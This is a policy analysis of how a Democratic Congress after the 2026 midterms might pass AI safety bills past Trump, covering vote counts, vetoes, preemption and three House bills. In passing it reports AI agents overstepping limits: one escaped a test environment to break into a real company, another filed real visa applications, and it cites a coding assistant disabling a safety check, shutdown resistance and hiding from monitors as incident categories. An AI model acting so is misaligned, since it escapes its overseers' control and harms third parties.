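From January, Democrats can pass almost any AI bill in the House, but they will need Republican help to turn it into law. If Trump accepts a bill, it needs about five Republican votes in the Senate and none in the House. Overriding a veto would take about a dozen Republican senators and as many as 34 Republican representatives. Trump's remarks on "60 Minutes" made a veto look a little less likely, but he didn't say which bill he would sign.

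### The votes

A bill becomes law when both houses pass the same text and the president signs it. A simple majority can pass a bill in either house, but in the Senate most bills first need 60 votes to end debate (cloture). If the president vetoes a bill, Congress can override the veto with two-thirds of those voting in each house. A president who doesn't object to a bill but doesn't want to endorse it might leave it unsigned, in which case it becomes law after ten days, not counting Sundays, as long as Congress is still in session.

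Democrats won 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169, and 55 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm alert dated 17 November. Ten House races and one Senate race then had no declared winner. The table assumes that every member votes and that Democrats stay united.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
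|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a bill in the House | 218 | 256 | 0 |
| Cloture in the Senate | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| Veto override in the House | 290 | 256 | 34 |
| Veto override in the Senate | 67 | 55 | 12 |

If Democrats won every undecided race, they would need four Republicans for cloture, and 24 representatives and 11 senators for an override.

Democrats could lose 38 Democratic votes in the House and still pass a bill. In the Senate, they could abolish the 60-vote rule by a simple majority, but that would do little to help a bill Trump opposed, because they would still be about 12 votes short of overriding a veto.

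Those 12 would be roughly a quarter of Republican senators, and they would have to defy a president of their own party on a bill he had just rejected. Congress overrode Trump once in his first term, on the annual defence bill, when he had less than three weeks left in office. In January 2026 the House failed to override his veto of a Colorado water project bill, which it had earlier passed without opposition. Republicans who vote for an AI bill may likewise drop their support once Trump opposes it.

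Trump's attitude also affects whether a bill can pass the Senate. A Republican senator has little reason to cast the sixtieth vote for a Democratic bill if Trump will veto it, because the vote would anger him without producing a law.

### "Mr. Veto" and the November remarks

Before the midterms, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, which Giella took to mean refusing any legislation led by Democrats. Taken literally, the promise means he would veto such a bill whatever it contained, so nobody would gain anything by negotiating with him over audits or state laws. If he meant what he told Douthat about working with Democrats, those negotiations could affect whether he signs a bill.

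Trump could keep the promise and still sign an AI law by distinguishing between Democratic bills and bipartisan ones. The FRONTIER Act's lead sponsor, Obernolte, is a Republican. But in a Democratic House, Democratic leaders will decide which bills get a vote, so Trump could describe almost any bill as led by Democrats if he wanted a reason to veto it.

Neither statement binds Trump. The interview is more recent, but the promise is easier to keep, since a president can veto a bill without anyone's cooperation. The remarks are probably most useful to Republicans who already want AI rules. They can now tell colleagues that the president doesn't object in principle, but not that he supports a particular bill, which is what a nervous senator would want to know.

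The first test could come in the "lame duck" session between the election and January. On 9 November, the day after the broadcast, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said Congress could pass his shutdown bill then. House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, nine days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

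Republicans control both houses until 3 January, so Speaker Mike Johnson decides whether the House votes on Lieu's bill. If a bill reaches Trump in roughly the last ten days of the session and Congress then adjourns, he can block it by not signing it, and Congress cannot override him. Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

### The main bills

Three House bills cover most of what Congress has been discussing on the safety of advanced AI. None appears to have left committee by early December 2026.

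| Bill | Sponsors | Who would have duties | Effect on state AI laws | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Companies that offer others an AI system built with over $100 million of computing, and that earned at least $500 million from it the year before | None, apart from keeping company submissions out of public records | In the House Homeland Security Committee since July |
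| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | Moran alone | Developers of models that the Commerce Department designates as significant risks to national security or public safety | Leaves state duties in place but limits how states can use the federal reports | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee since June |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Three Republicans, led by Jay Obernolte, and three Democrats, led by Lori Trahan | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for larger companies | Preempts new state duties on frontier AI disclosure, audits and incident reports | In two House committees since July; Trahan is revising it |

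### The AI Kill Switch Act

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a company would have to keep the ability to stop its AI system from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. It would also have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. These are incidents outside testing in which a system:

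- resists a lawful instruction to shut down;
- hides its abilities or actions from the people monitoring it;
- does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- escapes its developer's or operator's control in some other way.

After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to slow, restrict or shut down the system. The Secretary would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the rules and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

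Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued that the bill closes a gap, because no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models when something goes wrong. Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, praised the bill too, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Bill Gates disagreed with the whole approach, telling NBC News that AI systems can't yet seize computers and resist a shutdown, and he wanted compulsory monitoring instead, Giella reported. The two ideas are more compatible than Gates suggests, since an official can't order a shutdown in time without knowing what a system is doing.

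The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the bill excludes incidents in structured testing and applies to systems offered to third parties. The break-in began in a test and involved a model OpenAI hadn't released. A lawyer could reply that the bill defines "red-teaming", one kind of testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and the agent had left that environment. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence that says whether the bill covers such incidents.

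The definition of an incident is otherwise very broad. Outside testing, a system counts as out of control if it pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. The listed examples include changing a safety restriction without permission, so a coding assistant that switched off a safety check to finish its work would arguably qualify. The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate, but the company would have to obey it while arguing that it was excessive.

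This ought to worry some Democrats, because the Homeland Security Secretary works for Trump, whose administration has already quarrelled with Anthropic over the company's own limits on military use. The bill may also be easier for Trump to sign than its name suggests, since it would give one of his own officials a switch.

The bill would also leave SB 53 and the other state laws in place. If Trump signed it on its own, he would be accepting federal duties without getting preemption in return. That is less of a concession than it sounds, because no state can order a nationwide shutdown and the bill does little to replace the state laws he dislikes.

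### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June, about a month before the Hugging Face case became public, and is its only listed sponsor (LegiScan, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026). The Commerce Department would have 180 days to decide which models and developers the law applies to. Those developers would have to report certain events within seven days, or sooner if the events involved an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm.

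The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require developers to report dangerous abilities as well as accidents. If a company found that its model could greatly speed up the making of biological weapons, or automate AI research in ways with serious security implications, it would have to tell the government even if nothing had gone wrong. It would also have to report an accident that it avoided only by luck. Fines could reach $2 million a day.

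The Hugging Face break-in would probably have met these conditions. The bill exempts some behaviour that a developer deliberately provokes in a test, but it separately covers abilities that could seriously help attacks on important software or infrastructure, and OpenAI had seen such an ability used against a real company.

In exchange for candour, the bill would bar anyone from using a report as evidence in a civil or criminal case against the developer that sent it, and bar federal, state and local governments from using it to regulate that developer. Governments could still act to prevent a danger, enforce the reporting law itself, or prosecute with evidence they found independently. Moran's approach is almost the opposite of the threat in Trump's jail story, and it should make companies quicker to admit a serious mistake.

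Trump could sign Moran's bill without changing his policy much, because his White House was already asking for similar reports. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website after a practice form failed to load. None went through. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force then told developers they must disclose such incidents immediately, and it put Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, in charge of designing the disclosure process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The bill would add deadlines and fines, and it would still apply after Trump left office.

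It would not reduce companies' state paperwork. A developer would still have to file a separate report with California under SB 53, though California couldn't use the federal report against the developer.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is the main bill for a federal standard. Besides the audits and licensed assessors, it would make developers report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if lives were at immediate risk. The bill counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident, with no exception for testing, so OpenAI would very likely have had to report the Hugging Face break-in.

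The bill also covers models that companies use only internally. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would normally send the government a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from its own use of its models. This addresses a weakness in laws that apply only after a model's release, since a company may use its most capable model for months before selling it.

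For the very largest developers, the licensed assessors would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. That is much harder than checking whether a company followed its own safety plan, as the ordinary yearly audit would. Two competent assessors could disagree about the chance of a disaster by a factor of ten, and the bill leaves a lot to regulations that a new Under Secretary for AI Security would write.

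The bill that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model gives companies more protection than Lieu's bill does. The Secretary would have to justify an order at an expedited hearing if the developer asked for one, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Defying an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and the House text also provides for a prison sentence of up to ten years for anyone who does so wilfully. Unlike Lieu's bill, this bill would let officials act on an imminent danger before an incident happened.

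On 1 December Trahan announced a stricter version. *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan 2026) describes placing independent evaluators permanently inside the largest laboratories, requiring reports of near misses, and letting the government pause a model when its developer fails to deal adequately with a catastrophic risk. The last change matters most because the July bill requires an imminent catastrophic risk before anyone can suspend a model, whereas inadequate precautions could be enough under the new version. That would be a lower threshold, and it is the kind of rule most likely to make Trump cite China.

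Other proposals are less far along. On 19 November, two Democrats and a Utah Republican, Celeste Maloy, announced a plan for AI safety legislation (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). In September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed their leaders to hold a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Democrats also want to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. One House Democrat published a draft for this on the same day that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

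### The bargain over preemption

Trump wants to preempt state AI laws, but a Democratic Congress won't agree to that without getting something in return. The obvious trade is federal duties on AI companies, which Democrats want but can't easily enact over a veto. The July version of the FRONTIER Act is roughly what that deal might look like.

Trump would get a single set of safety rules for frontier models and an end to similar duties in California, New York and Illinois. He would also get to sign a law in an area where voters of both parties want the government to act. In return, he would have to accept a new regulator and give up the lawsuit protection that the White House wanted for developers in March, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported.

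The FRONTIER Act would also take away some of Trump's own power. In June his Commerce Department put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it had to cut off everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month, according to Roll Call. The act would make its own procedure the only one allowed for imminent catastrophic risks. A company would therefore have a much better case for challenging such controls in court, though officials might still use them on other grounds.

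Democrats would get binding duties that apply in every state and last beyond Trump's presidency. California, New York and Illinois can already regulate many of the most important developers, but none of them can suspend a dangerous model nationwide.

Preemption would override some of the strictest rules now in force or about to take effect. Trahan describes Illinois's law as the first in the country to require yearly independent safety audits of frontier laboratories, and she says California will soon certify evaluators who work with the companies. States would also lose the chance to act first when the next danger appears. Charlie Bullock made this objection to the June draft, which would have preempted far more. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption clause made it harmful on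 balance as written.

Democrats also have a problem with enforcement that better drafting of the preemption clause wouldn't solve. Until January 2029, the new regulator would be an appointee of Trump's Commerce Secretary. If the regulator enforced the law weakly, California could no longer fall back on SB 53. The FRONTIER Act partly deals with this by letting state attorneys general receive the incident reports and sue companies for penalties themselves. But if the US Attorney General then sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait. A Justice Department that wanted to protect a company could therefore delay the state's case by filing a weak one of its own.

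Still, a Democrat might reasonably accept two years of weak enforcement in exchange for a law that lasts decades. The next administration would inherit the duties, the audits and the licensing system without having to get them through the Senate.

Democrats now want more in return for a deal than they did in June. Under the "floor preemption" that Trahan proposed in November, stricter state laws would survive, so Trump would get little of what he wanted from it.

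A deal could limit state rules on some duties more than on others. Incident reports are the easiest for states to give up, because sending the same facts to several governments on different deadlines adds little safety. Audits are harder to give up, since a strict auditor in one state may find something that a lenient federal one misses. Congress could bar states from exceeding federal reporting requirements but let them set audit rules stricter than a federal minimum. Developers would still complain about the audits, but they would have one reporting system, and Trump could call the deal a national standard.

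### Who would refuse

Lieu is the most important Democrat to have set a condition for preemption. He accepts that federal rules can displace state ones if Congress sets a reasonable standard, but he would reject a bill that treated the federal standard as a ceiling, Broadband Breakfast reported. He is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that would set a federal floor. As caucus chair he will help set the House's agenda, so the July version of the FRONTIER Act may never get a vote, even though three Democrats sponsored it.

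Some Democrats will probably refuse any preemption, especially in a deal with Trump, who ordered his Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws.

Republicans might refuse because of the federal duties. In September most of them seemed more worried about overregulating AI than about AI itself, according to *Trump bashes AI regulations as rift in Congress widens* (Boudreaux, 2026). Johnson complained that legislatures tend to "cover things up with red tape". The Republicans who lead the House Science Committee were more focused on investigating whether foreigners were behind the opposition to data centres. A few others, including Hawley, were more cautious about AI.

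Some Republicans would also object to preemption itself. Several Republican governors have defended their states' right to regulate AI, and senators from those states may be reluctant to vote against their governor's position.

These refusals make a bargain harder to pass, because it would lose votes in both parties. If 10 Democratic senators voted against any preemption, the bill would need 15 Republican votes for cloture instead of five. Fifteen Republican senators seem unlikely to accept audits, a new regulator and a power to suspend models unless Trump asked them to. He would have to campaign for a bargain, whereas he would mainly have to avoid opposing a bill without preemption, and "I don't mind guardrails" falls well short of campaigning.

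*Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argued in June that preemption would require a bipartisan compromise, even though Republicans then controlled Congress and the White House. That argument is stronger now because Trump can no longer warn Democrats that Republicans will pass a bill without them if they don't help write one. Democrats can wait, and if they do, the states will keep their laws.

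Waiting is risky for Democrats too, because only a few states regulate frontier AI and a serious accident could happen before 2029. Trahan argued that the risks "are not waiting for the next election". Her party may still be tempted to wait for a Democratic president, particularly if AI looks like a good issue for the 2028 campaign.

### What analysts expect from the new Congress

The newsletter Transformer was among the more optimistic about strong rules. Its November 2026 article *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* said that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. Campaign groups funded by the AI industry had done poorly in the elections, while groups in favour of safety rules had done well. This might make members of Congress less afraid to vote for regulation, whatever they think of its merits.

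Transformer also found that AI didn't seem to decide many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. This weakens Trahan's claim that voters gave Democrats a clear message about AI. She cited exit polls and more than 40 local ballots in 10 states, where voters chose limits on data centres in all but one. But someone who votes against a data centre may care about electricity bills and have no opinion on whether OpenAI should pay for an independent audit.

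The libertarian Cato Institute drew a different conclusion from the need for Trump's signature. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), a blog post published five days after the interview, argues that many new members want heavy regulation but their bills have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers a light touch. The two sides might therefore settle on a light-touch law that deals with the main concerns.

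This is plausible if Democrats prefer a weak law to none. But several states already have strong laws, so Democrats may prefer no federal law, especially if the weak one came with preemption. A light-touch law without preemption has better prospects. The AI Incident Reporting Act is the closest existing example, and it also requires the least from Trump.

WilmerHale expected the quickest results from congressional oversight, which Trump can't veto. It predicted that the new majorities would use hearings, document requests and subpoenas to examine how federal agencies handle AI, including chip exports to China and the military's use of AI. It also expected questions about how companies test their models before release and about the companies' donations to Trump's White House ballroom.

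Investigations can give Congress new information, though they can't impose duties on a developer. If a committee obtained a laboratory's internal account of an accident, moderate senators of both parties might find it harder to vote against incident reporting. WilmerHale also advised companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to make sure these match what they tell Congress and regulators. Democrats can now ask the companies that signed the September accord what reviews they have carried out, a consequence Trump may not have intended.

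Smith and her co-authors thought a federal standard was possible, and they expected a lasting patchwork of state laws. Both could happen if the federal standard sets a minimum that states can exceed, or if it covers only frontier models, as the FRONTIER Act does. They also thought the election could bring closer ties to Europe.

Democrats are promising more than protection from catastrophe. Trahan wrote that Americans want to know who is responsible when an AI agent hurts someone and whether their jobs will exist in five years. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) also described Democrats as turning to preventing serious harm. A broader agenda gives negotiators more to trade, but a bill that covers liability, jobs and catastrophic risk would probably struggle to keep the support of even five Republican senators.

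None of these forecasts appears to rest on the "60 Minutes" interview. Transformer, Cato and Smith and her co-authors based theirs mainly on the election result and the president's role in lawmaking, and the hearings WilmerHale forecast don't depend on his opinion. After the broadcast, Londono still described the administration as favouring light-touch regulation. Trahan went further on 1 December, more than three weeks after Trump had said he didn't mind guardrails. She wrote that his administration had argued "at every turn" that even the most basic ones would surrender the lead to China.

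She replied that California's law had been in force since January without driving the leading AI companies out of the state. That is decent evidence about a law that mostly requires disclosure, but much weaker evidence about embedded evaluators or a power to pause models, since no American developer has yet been subject to either.
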